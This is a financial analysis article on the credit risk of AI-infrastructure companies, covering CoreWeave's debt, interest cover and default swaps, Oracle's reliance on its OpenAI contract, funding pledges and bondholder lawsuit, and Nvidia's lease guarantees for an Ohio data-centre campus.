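CoreWeave's revenue in the three months to the end of September was $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier, according to its *Disciplined Growth at Scale Drives Record Third Quarter Revenue and Expanding Margins* (2026). Operating income, the profit after running costs and the falling value of equipment, was $207 million. Net interest expense was $846 million, and the company lost $709 million overall.

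Analysts use interest cover, which is profit divided by interest costs, to judge how easily a company can pay its lenders. CoreWeave earned 24 cents of operating income for each dollar of interest, an interest cover of 0.24. The company prefers to emphasise adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), which excludes the yearly loss of value on chips and other equipment, as well as items such as share-based pay. Its adjusted EBITDA was $2.26 billion, which gives interest cover of 2.7.

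| Third quarter of 2026 | Profit | Interest cover |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | $207 million | 0.24 |
| Adjusted operating income | $379 million | 0.45 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $2,256 million | 2.7 |

Depreciation accounts for most of the difference, at nearly $1.9 billion in the quarter. It takes no cash out of the company, so adjusted EBITDA is the better guide to whether CoreWeave can pay next quarter's interest. Depreciation is still a real cost, because the company's main assets, its chips, age quickly. CoreWeave has to repay its secured loans before the chips lose their value, so the same $2.26 billion has to cover those repayments as well as interest. That makes adjusted EBITDA a poor guide to whether the company can pay off its debt.

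CoreWeave's operating results clearly improved in the third quarter. Its operating income for the first nine months of the year was $14 million, according to dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026), which implies an operating loss of $193 million in the first half. But its debt also grew, from $35.1 billion at the end of June to $46.9 billion at the end of September.

The reason is capital expenditure, which rose from $9.4 billion in the second quarter to $14.5 billion in the third, almost four times revenue. Adjusted EBITDA after interest covered about $1.4 billion of that, so CoreWeave needed roughly $13 billion from other sources. Additional debt supplied $11.8 billion. The company's cash also fell by $1.4 billion to $4.12 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *CoreWeave Pops On Beat And Raise* (2026). These two amounts only approximately match the shortfall because customer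 deposits and unpaid bills also affect cash.

CoreWeave forecasts a fourth-quarter interest bill of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion. Its full-year forecast implies adjusted operating income of about $800 million that quarter, which would cover about 73% of the interest, up from 45% in the third quarter. The company doesn't expect an adjusted profit until the first half of 2028, so it needs lenders to remain willing to lend through more than a year of further losses.

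CoreWeave does not have to repay any of its main dollar bonds before June 2030. *CoreWeave Anleihe* lists four issues, one due that month, two in 2031 and one in July 2032. Through 2027, the more pressing payments are interest and the instalments on secured loans. A five-year default swap bought in October 2026 runs until December 2031, so it covers the dates on which CoreWeave must repay or replace three of the four issues.

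### Bond yields compared with the default swaps

An investor who buys a CoreWeave bond and insures it against default should earn roughly what a US government bond pays. If the bond yields 16% and Treasuries yield about 5%, the insurance should cost around 11% a year, or 1,100 basis points. Prices in October were consistent with this, as the yield on the 2031 bonds briefly passed 16% and the default swap cost about 1,090 basis points on 19 October.

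The two prices stayed close afterwards. On 1 December the 2031 bonds cost about 79 cents on the dollar and yielded 16.17%, about 1,128 basis points more than Treasuries, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*. The swap cost about 1,167 basis points. It makes sense that the swap cost slightly more. If CoreWeave defaulted and its bonds fetched 40 cents, a buyer at 79 cents would lose 39 cents, while the seller of a swap would owe 60 cents.

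Bond investors wanted much the same reward for the risk, so a few unusual swap trades are unlikely to have produced the record. The match doesn't rule out that both groups are too pessimistic, because many of the same funds trade in both markets and have a reason to close any gap between the prices.

A price of 79 cents also suggests that bondholders expected the company to keep paying interest for some time but doubted it would repay everything it owed. If they had expected an immediate default, the bonds would have traded close to what creditors would recover, perhaps 40 cents or less.

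### CoreWeave's defence

Mike Intrator, the chief executive, argues that CoreWeave borrows only to meet orders it already has. "Customer contracts come first, and investment follows," he said when CoreWeave released its third-quarter results, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave targets 2028 profitability as AI demand surges*. The company said that cash from existing contracts would be enough to repay its current debt and any further borrowing needed to fulfil those contracts.

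CoreWeave's backlog rose from about $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion at the end of September, which was 2.8 times its debt. In October, Deutsche Bank estimated that about two-thirds of the backlog came from customers with investment-grade ratings, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Caterpillar, according to UA.News. Nitin Agrawal, the chief financial officer, later said that one customer's share of the backlog had fallen from 80% to less than 10%.

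But the backlog is future revenue, and CoreWeave has to spend a great deal to earn it. If CoreWeave earned the third quarter's adjusted EBITDA margin of 62% on all $132.5 billion, it would bring in about $82 billion. Repaying today's debt would leave about $35 billion. CoreWeave would have to use that to pay interest, which is heading for more than $4 billion a year, and to buy the remaining chips and equipment it needs to serve those customers. The chips might still earn something after the contracts end. The company's claim is plausible on these numbers, but they leave limited room for delays or unpaid bills.

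CoreWeave's definition of backlog makes the revenue subject to delivery and to keeping the service available. The company expected to start delivering on more than half of the backlog by the end of 2026, according to TradingPedia's *CoreWeave Surges 14% on Strong Earnings and Guidance Hike* (2026). That leaves tens of billions of dollars of contracts on which delivery won't have begun by then. In 2025 a delay made the company cut its revenue forecast. The affected customer agreed to a later schedule and CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract, Fortune (2025) reported. Such a delay still hurts a borrower, because interest remains due on the original schedule while the rent arrives later.

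The customers also have to be able to pay. OpenAI's contracts are worth up to $22.4 billion, about a sixth of the backlog, according to *CoreWeave Aktie*. CoreWeave's shares fell about 7% in late trading in early December, after the report that OpenAI had missed its revenue target. The same article cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round and expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. If OpenAI cut back, CoreWeave could try to rent the chips to someone else, but other AI companies might be cutting back at the same time.

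CoreWeave also expected to receive about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months of its November results. This money is cheaper than borrowing at 16%, and customers share the cost of building. But it is payment for work CoreWeave still has to do, so those customers will owe less later. At the third quarter's rate of capital spending, $9 billion would last about eight weeks.

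Agrawal expected CoreWeave to need less than $5 billion of new capital at the parent for 2027, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Sees Under $5 Billion in New Capital Needed for 2027 Backlog*. Besides the prepayments, the company had about $5 billion of agreed loans it hadn't yet drawn and about $9 billion of infrastructure already under construction. His estimate assumes CoreWeave signs no more contracts. It added about $28 billion to its backlog in the third quarter, and analysts expect it to spend about $50 billion a year from 2027 to the end of the decade, according to The Daily Upside. New customers could also make prepayments, but growth on that scale would probably require far more than $5 billion in total.

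Rising rental prices are CoreWeave's best answer to the fear that chips lose their value too quickly. The company told analysts that its prices rose twice during the quarter, by 25% in July and then by a further 10%, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Even two older generations of Nvidia chips, Ampere and Hopper, were renting for more, though reports differ on the period over which their prices rose. MarketBeat reports Agrawal as saying that new contracts for these chips paid 30% to 50% more than the original ones, while Gulf News (2026) reported a rise of the same size in a single quarter. MarketBeat's version is more plausible, since the original contracts may be several years old.

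Contracts for about 130,000 chips will expire in 2027. Agrawal estimated that these chips could bring in roughly $4 billion a year at current prices, or about $3.50 an hour per chip. If he is right, lenders who relied on renewals made a good decision. But that revenue could fall when chips become less scarce, and today's high prices encourage CoreWeave's competitors to build more capacity.

Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies' shares, thinks the business earns too little even with prices this high. He calculated a pre-tax return of only 2% to 3% on the capital invested in CoreWeave, well below the 5.9% it pays on the fixed part of its March loan. Agrawal said a sample five-year contract followed by a one-year renewal would return more than 30% a year before financing costs. Chanos compared current profit with all the company's capital, including equipment that has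 not started to earn rent, while Agrawal estimated the return over the whole life of a new contract, at today's prices and with no mention of delays. For CoreWeave's lenders, the important question is how quickly the company's actual return, now far below its cost of borrowing, will rise above it.

### Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity

Nvidia, which supplies most of CoreWeave's chips and owns just under 10% of the company, has agreed to buy any of CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until 13 April 2032. Despite this apparent protection for lenders, CoreWeave's implied chance of default rose from about 30% to 63% in the year to mid-October, as CNA noted.

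The size of the promise may be one reason. Agrawal described what appears to be the same agreement, a $6 billion contract from 2025 under which Nvidia took capacity that CoreWeave could take back for other customers. If $6 billion is the limit, it would cover about an eighth of CoreWeave's debt. Agrawal said other customers had now taken all of that capacity, and that CoreWeave currently had no arrangement for Nvidia to stand behind its data centres.

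That is good news about demand, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October that he was optimistic CoreWeave wouldn't need the help. But it leaves lenders unsure how much Nvidia would have to buy if those customers left. A promise to buy unsold capacity also wouldn't help if data centres were late, because CoreWeave needs working chips before it has capacity to sell. CoreWeave would be most likely to need Nvidia's money in a slump in AI demand, when Nvidia's own sales would be falling.

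### A record after good results

On 10 November CoreWeave said it would stop selling unsecured debt at the parent level through 2027 if yields stayed where they were. The company had relied heavily on such debt. It raised more than $10 billion from unsecured and convertible debt in the second quarter, according to CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026), and another $4.2 billion from convertible notes in the third.

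The decision spares existing bondholders from sharing their claim with many new ones. It also saves CoreWeave from paying around 16% on new bonds, more than twice the 7% to 7.5% it expected to pay on its next secured loan (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). However, borrowing through secured loans instead gives other lenders first claim on more of the company's future chips and contracts.

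Investors liked the plan at first. CoreWeave's shares rose 25% the next day, their largest gain since June 2025, according to Mint's *Why this American stock skyrocketed 25% but plunged 6% later* (2026). Intrator cancelled his plans to sell shares. By 12 November the 2031 bonds had risen to 82.25 cents on the dollar and the cost of default insurance had dropped, as Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave’s Bonds Signal Cooling Investor Angst On Elevated Debt Load* reported. Brian Venturo, a co-founder, then bought $30 million of the bonds and said he would hold them to maturity.

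The relief lasted less than two weeks. On 25 November the default swap reached 1,314 basis points, above the earlier peak of 1,289 on 5 November, a Deutsche Bank figure cited in UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*. The 2031 bonds fell to 74.23 cents and yielded 17.91%, according to *KI-Schulden*. CoreWeave had published no quarterly accounts since the good results that had reassured investors. SoftBank's spread also rose by 35 points that day, which suggests that investors were worried about AI borrowers in general.

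CoreWeave began marketing its next secured loan within days. The loan would pay for Nvidia chips for a data centre in Dalton, Georgia, and Meta's payments under a contract would help repay it, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*. Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for the $4.35 billion loan, which let CoreWeave cut the interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, World Journal's *需求強 CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本* reported.

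The parent's bonds also rose, even though its bondholders have no claim on the new chips until the loan's lenders have been repaid. The 2032 bonds recovered from a low of 71.75 cents on the dollar to 79.25 by 3 December. The cost of default insurance fell by more than 200 basis points that week but was still over twice its June level. CoreWeave's continued ability to raise money seems to have mattered more to bondholders than other lenders ranking ahead of them.

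## Oracle: an investment-grade borrower that depends on OpenAI

Oracle is much stronger financially than CoreWeave. Oracle (2026) reported in September that its operating income was $6.7 billion in the three months to the end of August 2026, 4.7 times its interest costs. CoreWeave's operating income covers only about a quarter of its interest. Even so, insuring Oracle's debt in mid-October cost about three times as much as insuring Meta's, and much of the difference comes from one customer, OpenAI.

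### The contract with OpenAI

In September 2025 Oracle announced a five-year contract to supply OpenAI with $300 billion of computing power, according to CNA's *Oracle sued by bondholders over losses tied to AI buildout*. The contract covers up to 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, as Asianet Newsable's *Behind Oracle’s AI Boom Lies A Balance-Sheet Time Bomb* reported. Spread evenly, it would bring in $60 billion a year, compared with Oracle's total revenue of $67.4 billion in the year to May 2026.

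Oracle has to commit most of the money before OpenAI pays. Property developers borrow from banks to construct the buildings, and Oracle agrees to rent them for many years. The Los Angeles Times reported that banks were arranging $38 billion of loans for sites in Texas and Wisconsin and about $18 billion for one in New Mexico in autumn 2025. Oracle then fills the buildings with chips and earns revenue over the following years as customers use them.

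If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent. Oracle's *Annual Report* (2026) warns that if a key customer can't pay, the company could be stuck with leases, equipment and financing for capacity that earns nothing. The leases also typically differ from the customer contracts in length and price, so even if OpenAI pays in full for five years, Oracle may have to find new tenants for some of the space afterwards.

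Oracle has never published OpenAI's share of its backlog. *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that bondholders suing the company allege OpenAI accounted for about $300 billion of the $455.3 billion backlog in August 2025. A year later the backlog had grown to $664 billion, so OpenAI's share would be about 45% if its part is still near $300 billion. The backlog also turns into revenue slowly. In the quarter to November 2025, the total was 433% higher than a year earlier, but the part due to become revenue within 12 months had grown by only 40%.

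Newer customers cover more of the cost themselves, either by paying Oracle in advance for the chips or by buying the chips and supplying them to Oracle. Oracle (2026) valued these arrangements at $75 billion in June and said they explained most of the growth in its backlog over the previous two quarters. The OpenAI contract predates those quarters, so the arrangements probably protect Oracle less against OpenAI than against its newer customers.

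This dependence made Oracle's default swaps useful to investors worried about AI in general. OpenAI is a private company, so nobody can bet against its shares on a stock exchange. Microsoft and Alphabet have other large businesses and much higher credit ratings, so even a severe disappointment in AI might barely affect their ability to repay. Oracle had borrowed heavily, had a weaker rating and relied on OpenAI. By November 2025, its swaps were the market's preferred way to hedge or bet against the AI boom, according to Bloomberg. Lisa Shalett, chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, said she looked at Oracle's spread first thing every morning (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2026, *Oracle defused ‘the key risk going into 2026,’ BofA argues*).

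Banks had a more direct reason to buy protection. A bank that lends to the developer of an Oracle site relies on Oracle's rent for repayment, so it can offset some of its risk by insuring Oracle's debt. Morgan Stanley's analysts thought in November 2025 that these construction loans might be driving more of the demand for protection than Oracle's own bonds. Banks could drop the hedges once they sold the loans to other investors. Oracle's spread therefore partly reflects developers' loans, which Oracle does not owe, and fears about other companies.

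### Spending more than it earns

In fiscal 2026, which ended on 31 May 2026, Oracle's operating cash flow rose 54% to $32.0 billion. The company had aimed to spend $50 billion on capital expenditure, The Standard reported in *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates raising worries over growing debt*. It spent $55.7 billion, up from $21.2 billion a year earlier, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up*. Free cash flow was therefore −$23.7 billion, and Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion from shareholders during the year.

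| Quarter | Operating cash flow | of which large customer prepayments | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2025 | $8.1 billion | none | $8.5 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| September to November 2025 | $2.1 billion | none | $12.0 billion | −$10.0 billion |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | $7.2 billion | none | $18.6 billion | −$11.5 billion |
| March to May 2026 | $14.6 billion | $4.6 billion | $16.5 billion | −$1.9 billion |
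| June to August 2026 | $23.1 billion | $11.4 billion | $28.5 billion | −$5.4 billion |

Customers' advance payments account for much of the apparent recovery in the last two quarters. Without them, free cash flow in the summer of 2026 would have been about −$16.8 billion, the worst of the five quarters. Oracle reports that these prepayments have a "significant financing component": customers pay so far ahead that they are in effect lending Oracle money. Oracle repays them in computing power instead of cash. This is better for bondholders than another bond, but these customers will owe less later, as with CoreWeave's prepayments.

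Oracle's borrowings fell from $129.5 billion to $125.3 billion in the three months to 31 August. It had sold $20 billion of new shares over the summer and used some of its cash to repay debt. It held $36.4 billion in cash, more than enough to cover the $7.6 billion it owed within the next 12 months. Interest still cost 55% more than in the same quarter of 2025, and rents were growing too. The long-term part of Oracle's lease liabilities rose by $3.9 billion in three months to $30.6 billion, which excludes leases that haven't started.

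### One notch above junk

S&P cut Oracle's credit rating in July 2026 to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*. Fitch rates the company BBB, one notch higher. Moody's affirmed Oracle's rating in the autumn but kept a negative outlook, which means it may cut the rating later, according to IBTimes UK's *Oracle Stock Under Pressure From Existing $125B Debt*. BondbloX's *Oracle's 5Y CDS spread hits all time highs* listed the Moody's rating as Baa2, the equivalent of BBB.

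If S&P cut Oracle's rating once more, it would rate the company junk, but Oracle's bonds would stay in Bloomberg's main investment-grade bond index. The index uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings, so either Fitch or Moody's would also have to cut its rating by two notches for the bonds to drop out.

If that happened, funds that track the index would have to sell, as would many pension funds and other investors whose rules forbid junk bonds. Insurers can often keep such bonds but must hold more capital against them. The natural buyers would be funds that specialise in junk debt, but the junk bond market is much smaller. In January Oracle was the largest borrower outside the financial industry in Bloomberg's high-grade index, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). The price would probably have to fall steeply to attract buyers for that much debt at once.

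Investors who needed to sell would take a loss even though Oracle had not missed a payment, while those free to keep the bonds would still receive all their interest. Investors who expect a downgrade have a reason to sell early, so much of the fall in price could happen before it. On 4 December Oracle's 2036 bonds, which pay 5.7% interest, yielded a record 8.91%, according to *Oracle Anleihe 2036* (2026). At that yield the bonds cost about 80 cents on the dollar.

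A downgrade isn't a credit event, but it would almost certainly raise the spread. Some of the demand for insurance on Oracle's debt may therefore come from investors who expect a downgrade but think a default is unlikely.

### The $20 billion limit

Oracle had calmed its lenders once before in 2026 by publishing a funding plan. Oracle (2026) announced on 1 February that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion in calendar 2026 by selling debt and shares. Its bonds had traded like junk for weeks, but investors placed record orders for a $25 billion bond sale the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026). Bank of America argued that Oracle had defused the main risk it faced entering 2026. The relief did not last, and by the summer the spread had passed the 198 basis points it reached in 2008.

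Oracle tried again at its investor day on 28 October. Infobae's *El tropiezo de ingresos de OpenAI dispara a niveles récord el riesgo* (2026) reported that the company would raise only another $20 billion from capital markets between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2030, half from shares and half from debt. Its shares rose about 11% that day, according to finanzen.at's *Oracle Just Capped How Much New Money It Will Raise* (2026), and its spread fell by the most in nearly nine months. The last comparable fall was therefore around the time of the February plan.

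On Monday 2 November Oracle raised the whole $20 billion. It sold 86.2 million shares at $116 each, 11.2% below the previous closing price. It also sold $10 billion of bonds due between 2029 and 2046, with interest rates of 7% to 8.65%. Oracle's interest bill over the summer equalled about 4.5% a year on its total borrowings, so the new debt is far more expensive than the old. The longest bonds yielded 3.35 percentage points more than US Treasuries, which is typical of junk bonds. Orders for the bonds peaked at $38 billion, almost four times the amount on sale, but Oracle's shares fell about 9% that day.

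Investors disagreed about why Oracle had moved so fast. Ehsan (2026), in *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*, asked how urgently the company needed cash, given the speed of the sale. Oracle had until May 2030 to use the $20 billion, yet it accepted a large discount on its shares and a high rate on its bonds within five days. It had also said in June that it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026.

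The other explanation is that Oracle wanted to end the uncertainty. While the $20 billion was outstanding, investors could expect Oracle to issue more shares and bonds at any time, which would hold down their prices. Oracle said later in November that it was the first large cloud company to secure all the money for its current round of investment.

Oracle's earlier announcements support this second explanation. In June it said it would raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, including the $20 billion of shares it sold over the summer. The November sale supplied the other half, so the total for the year was unchanged. In October Oracle added a promise to raise nothing more for the following three years. It also had $36.4 billion of cash at the end of August, which makes an emergency in early November unlikely.

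But lenders had reason to doubt that the limit would hold. Oracle raised at least $65 billion in calendar 2026 through the February bonds, the summer share sale and the November deals, although its February plan had allowed for no more than $50 billion.

The limit also still allows Oracle to take on obligations by signing leases, buying equipment on credit from suppliers and collecting prepayments, and developers can still borrow against its promise to pay rent. Morgan Stanley was sceptical of the funding claim for this reason and pointed to supplier financing and rising lease commitments, according to *Oracle Anleihen*. If the limit on debt applies to gross borrowing, as Infobae's account suggests, Oracle can't sell new bonds to replace old ones until fiscal 2031 and would have to repay each maturing bond out of cash.

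### Can Oracle meet its targets?

Reports often confuse Oracle's fiscal years with calendar years. *Oracle Anleihen*, for example, puts the company's return to positive free cash flow in the second half of 2028. Oracle's target is the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins seven months earlier, in December 2027.

| Target | Fiscal period | Calendar dates |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of at least $90 billion | 2027 | June 2026 to May 2027 |
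| Positive free cash flow | Second half of 2028 | December 2027 to May 2028 |
| Free cash flow of at least $30 billion | 2029 | June 2028 to May 2029 |
| Net debt below 3.5 times adjusted EBITDA | 2029 | June 2028 to May 2029 |
| Revenue of at least $225 billion | 2030 | June 2029 to May 2030 |

Oracle probably has enough money for fiscal 2027. It expects to spend up to $95 billion on data centres and equipment and to recover up to $25 billion of that from customers, which leaves $70 billion to fund. Operating cash flow without the large prepayments was 44% higher in the first quarter than a year earlier. If it grows at that rate all year, it will reach about $39 billion and leave a gap of $31 billion. Dividends and maturing debt add roughly $13 billion, bringing the total to about $44 billion. Oracle has raised $40 billion of that, and it began the year with $31 billion in cash.

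This calculation depends on Oracle keeping to its spending plan. It spent $28.5 billion in the first quarter, and three more quarters at that rate would bring the total to $114 billion. To stay within $95 billion, it has to cut spending to about $22 billion in each remaining quarter.

Fiscal 2028 looks harder to fund. Oracle expects capital expenditure to peak in fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2028, so the second year could cost about as much as the first, and this time the company has promised not to raise more money from investors. Oracle would have to cover any shortfall between June and November 2027 with money from its reserves, its customers or its suppliers. Its promise that spending will decline after fiscal 2028 is also recent. In its annual report, published in June, Oracle expected capital expenditure to keep rising in fiscal 2027 "and in the following fiscal years".

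The first cash-flow target is easier to meet than it sounds, because customers' prepayments count towards free cash flow. Oracle could report a positive figure for the second half of fiscal 2028 by signing a few large customers who pay in advance, even if its existing data centres still earned less than it was spending.

Free cash flow of $30 billion in fiscal 2029 will be much harder to reach. If revenue grows steadily from $90 billion to $225 billion, it will be about $166 billion that year. Oracle turned 47% of its revenue into operating cash flow in fiscal 2026, and the same proportion of $166 billion is about $79 billion. To have $30 billion left, Oracle would have to keep capital expenditure below $50 billion, roughly half of what it plans to spend in fiscal 2027. The proportion may improve as data centres fill up, since most of a data centre's cost comes before it opens, but it could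 also get worse because Oracle will pay more rent as more leases begin.

These targets also depend heavily on OpenAI. To meet them, Oracle has to increase its revenue by about $158 billion between fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2030. The OpenAI contract, at an average of $60 billion a year, would provide more than a third of that increase.

The leverage target is harder to interpret. Adjusted EBITDA in the first quarter was about $11.3 billion, or $45 billion at a yearly rate. Borrowings minus cash and securities were $88 billion, about twice that yearly figure. Including long-term lease liabilities raises the ratio to about 2.6, still well below Oracle's ceiling of 3.5 for fiscal 2029. Oracle has promised to add only $10 billion of bonds, which alone are unlikely to push it past the ceiling, so its definition of debt presumably includes more of its leases and other commitments. If so, the target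 suggests that those commitments will grow considerably before they shrink relative to earnings.

### The bondholders' lawsuit

On 14 January 2026 the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan sued Oracle in New York on behalf of investors who bought $18 billion of its bonds in September 2025, alleging that the company should have told them about its plans from the start. *Securities Class Action Against Oracle, Major US Banks*, published by the fund's lawyers, Scott+Scott, gives the case number as 150612/2026. The defendants also include Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, its former chief executive Safra Catz, its chief accounting officer and the 16 banks that sold the bonds.

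Oracle sold the bonds about two weeks after it announced the OpenAI contract. It warned in the offering document that it "may incur additional indebtedness in the future". The bondholders argue that "may" was misleading because Oracle already planned to borrow much more. The $38 billion of loans for the sites in Texas and Wisconsin came about seven weeks after the bond sale, and the price of the September bonds fell. The bondholders also say the document hid how heavily Oracle depended on building data centres for OpenAI.

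The lawsuit treats the $38 billion as money that Oracle obtained, but Bloomberg described it at the time as financing for data centres developed by another company, Vantage, with Oracle as the tenant. Whether such loans count as Oracle's "indebtedness" could matter to the case. Investors, however, demanded higher yields from Oracle regardless of who was formally the borrower.

On 2 December Justice Andrew Borrok refused to dismiss the case. He found that the investors had reasonably alleged that Oracle misled them about its overall credit and the value of the bonds, according to 中财网's *甲骨文误导债持人隐瞒OpenAI依赖 法官拒驳回* (2026). Oracle had attributed the jump in its backlog to "certain significant cloud contracts" without naming OpenAI, and the judge reportedly wrote that the company "could not speak a half-truth". He did not decide whether the allegations are true. Under the Securities Act of 1933,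 the investors generally need to prove only that the document contained an important misstatement or omission, not that Oracle intended to mislead anyone.

The lawsuit does not threaten Oracle's solvency, because any damages would be a fraction of the bonds' $18 billion total. The documents that both sides now have to exchange may matter more, since they could show how much of Oracle's backlog depends on OpenAI and on what terms. Separate claims are under way in Delaware, where a shareholder has accused Ellison and the board of concealing the risks of the data-centre programme (Corso, 2026, *Ellison, Oracle Board Accused Of Hiding AI Buildout Risks*).

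### OpenAI's missed target and the December record

On the evening of 3 December, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was falling short of its fourth-quarter revenue target. OpenAI had $50 billion of annualised revenue at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to the Hindustan Times version, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That implies a target of around $62 billion. Annualised revenue, which combines income from current subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, had hardly changed in two months. People familiar with the matter blamed much of the slowdown on the disappointing reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

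Oracle's spread jumped the next morning. ICE put it at 393.31 basis points at 9:20 in New York, up 22.82, while Markit's figure for the day was 384.87, up 21.27. Both were records. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% to their lowest in more than three years, and the yield on its 2031 bonds reached 8.47%, CNA reported. Assuming the usual 40% recovery rate, the two spreads imply about a 27% to 28% chance of default within five years, up from 21% in mid-October.

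The report about OpenAI explains that day's jump, but most of the rise since October had come earlier. Markit's figures imply a spread of about 364 on 3 December, the day after the court ruling. S&P, which owns Markit, had recorded 376.5 on 25 November, when the cost of insuring CoreWeave's and SoftBank's debt also jumped. Raising the $20 billion had reassured Oracle's lenders only briefly.

The missed target is less decisive than the market's reaction might suggest, because one month of the quarter remained and the figures came from unnamed people. OpenAI said its advertising business was growing quickly and it saw new opportunities in areas such as cybersecurity. It had also said it ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet.

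OpenAI's revenue was too small to cover its commitments even before the shortfall. It has promised to buy around $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade, and its contract with Oracle alone averages $60 billion a year. Even if OpenAI had reached the $62 billion target, an average year's payment to Oracle would have left almost nothing for its other suppliers or its staff. The $130 billion would cover a little over two years of average payments to Oracle if OpenAI spent it on nothing else. In internal documents from 2025, OpenAI forecast a loss of $74 billion in 2028.

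OpenAI therefore has to keep raising money from investors, or persuade others to support its contracts, as Nvidia has discussed doing for its leases. Slower growth makes both harder. OpenAI recently cut the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was seeking, although the round still valued the company at $1.25 trillion.

Oracle said in November that the OpenAI contract was "fully funded", meaning that Oracle has the money to build the data centres. Lenders also need to know whether OpenAI will have the money to rent them, which the statement doesn't address. With its cash and profitable software business, Oracle could probably survive a year or two of trouble at OpenAI without missing a payment. But a five-year default swap covers most of the period in which OpenAI is supposed to pay.

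## Nvidia and Broadcom: chip makers that help finance their customers

Unlike CoreWeave and Oracle, Nvidia is not short of cash. In the three months to 25 October 2026 it made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Its debt in July was only about $33 billion, but the cost of insuring that debt rose from about 40 basis points in June to 101 in October and 147 in late November. Much of the rise came from Nvidia's promises to pay some of its customers' bills if the customers can't. Broadcom, which makes custom AI chips, has made similar promises, and in October its debt cost more to insure than Nvidia's.

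### How a customer's trouble reaches its supplier

A supplier provides vendor financing when it lends to its customers, guarantees their debts or invests in them so that they can buy its products. Nvidia (2026) said in its report for the quarter to July that it had started to do this on a large scale because AI developers and smaller cloud companies wanted far more computing power but could not sign long leases or borrow at investment-grade rates on their own credit.

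Suppose an AI company wants to rent a data centre and fill it with $10 billion of chips. The landlord's bank doubts that the company will pay rent for 20 years, so the chip maker guarantees up to $3 billion of the rent. The bank then lends the landlord the money to build the data centre, and the AI company buys the chips. The guarantee brings the chip maker $10 billion of sales and costs it nothing as long as the AI company pays its rent.

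If demand for AI weakens, the AI company could stop paying rent and cancel its order for the next generation of chips. The chip maker would then lose the sales and have to honour the guarantee in the same year. A new tenant would reduce the loss, but would be hard to find because other AI companies would also have too much computing power. An ordinary insurer protects itself by covering thousands of unrelated risks. By contrast, a chip maker that guarantees its own customers is most likely to face claims when its main business is doing badly.

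### The Ohio guarantees

Nvidia's largest guarantee is for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, which SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is developing for OpenAI. Rooprai and Bautzer reported in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* that Nvidia agreed on 17 August to provide up to $105 billion of support for the site and to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. The guarantees cover nine data centres with 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, which OpenAI will rent under 20-year leases. In return, the buildings will contain only Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions.

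None of these guarantees has started yet. Each begins when its building is ready and the lease starts. Nvidia expects the first to begin in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts on 31 January 2028. The amount at risk will grow as more buildings open and shrink as OpenAI pays its rent. A guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

If OpenAI stopped paying rent on a finished building, Nvidia would not owe the main payment immediately. Perera (2026), who analysed documents that SB Energy filed on 19 November, and The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* describe the following steps:

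1. The landlord sends a default notice to the tenant, an OpenAI affiliate, with a copy to Nvidia. The tenant has a set period in which to pay.
2. Nvidia then has a period of its own in which it can pay the rent to keep the lease alive, though it doesn't have to.
3. Nvidia checks the claim and chooses a remedy. It can take over the lease, make the landlord look for a new tenant or a buyer, let the lease end, or wait for up to a year while covering the project's costs.
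4. Where the landlord has to find someone else, it first tries to let the building at the same rent and, if that fails, tries to sell it.
5. Nvidia pays whatever shortfall remains, up to its limit.

OpenAI has also promised to repay anything Nvidia pays out. The Next Web noted that this promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

The Next Web's headline makes the arrangement sound safer than it is. Nvidia describes its guarantees as covering "defined portions of lease and power payments", so they do protect the landlord against lost rent. The value of an empty data centre depends mainly on what another tenant would pay, so if AI demand collapsed, guaranteeing the building's value would probably cost Nvidia about as much as guaranteeing the rent.

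By 17 November Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees, according to Perera. It had paid the $1.5 billion for future shares in SB Energy, and it has agreed to buy about the same amount again if SB Energy raises enough money when it goes public.

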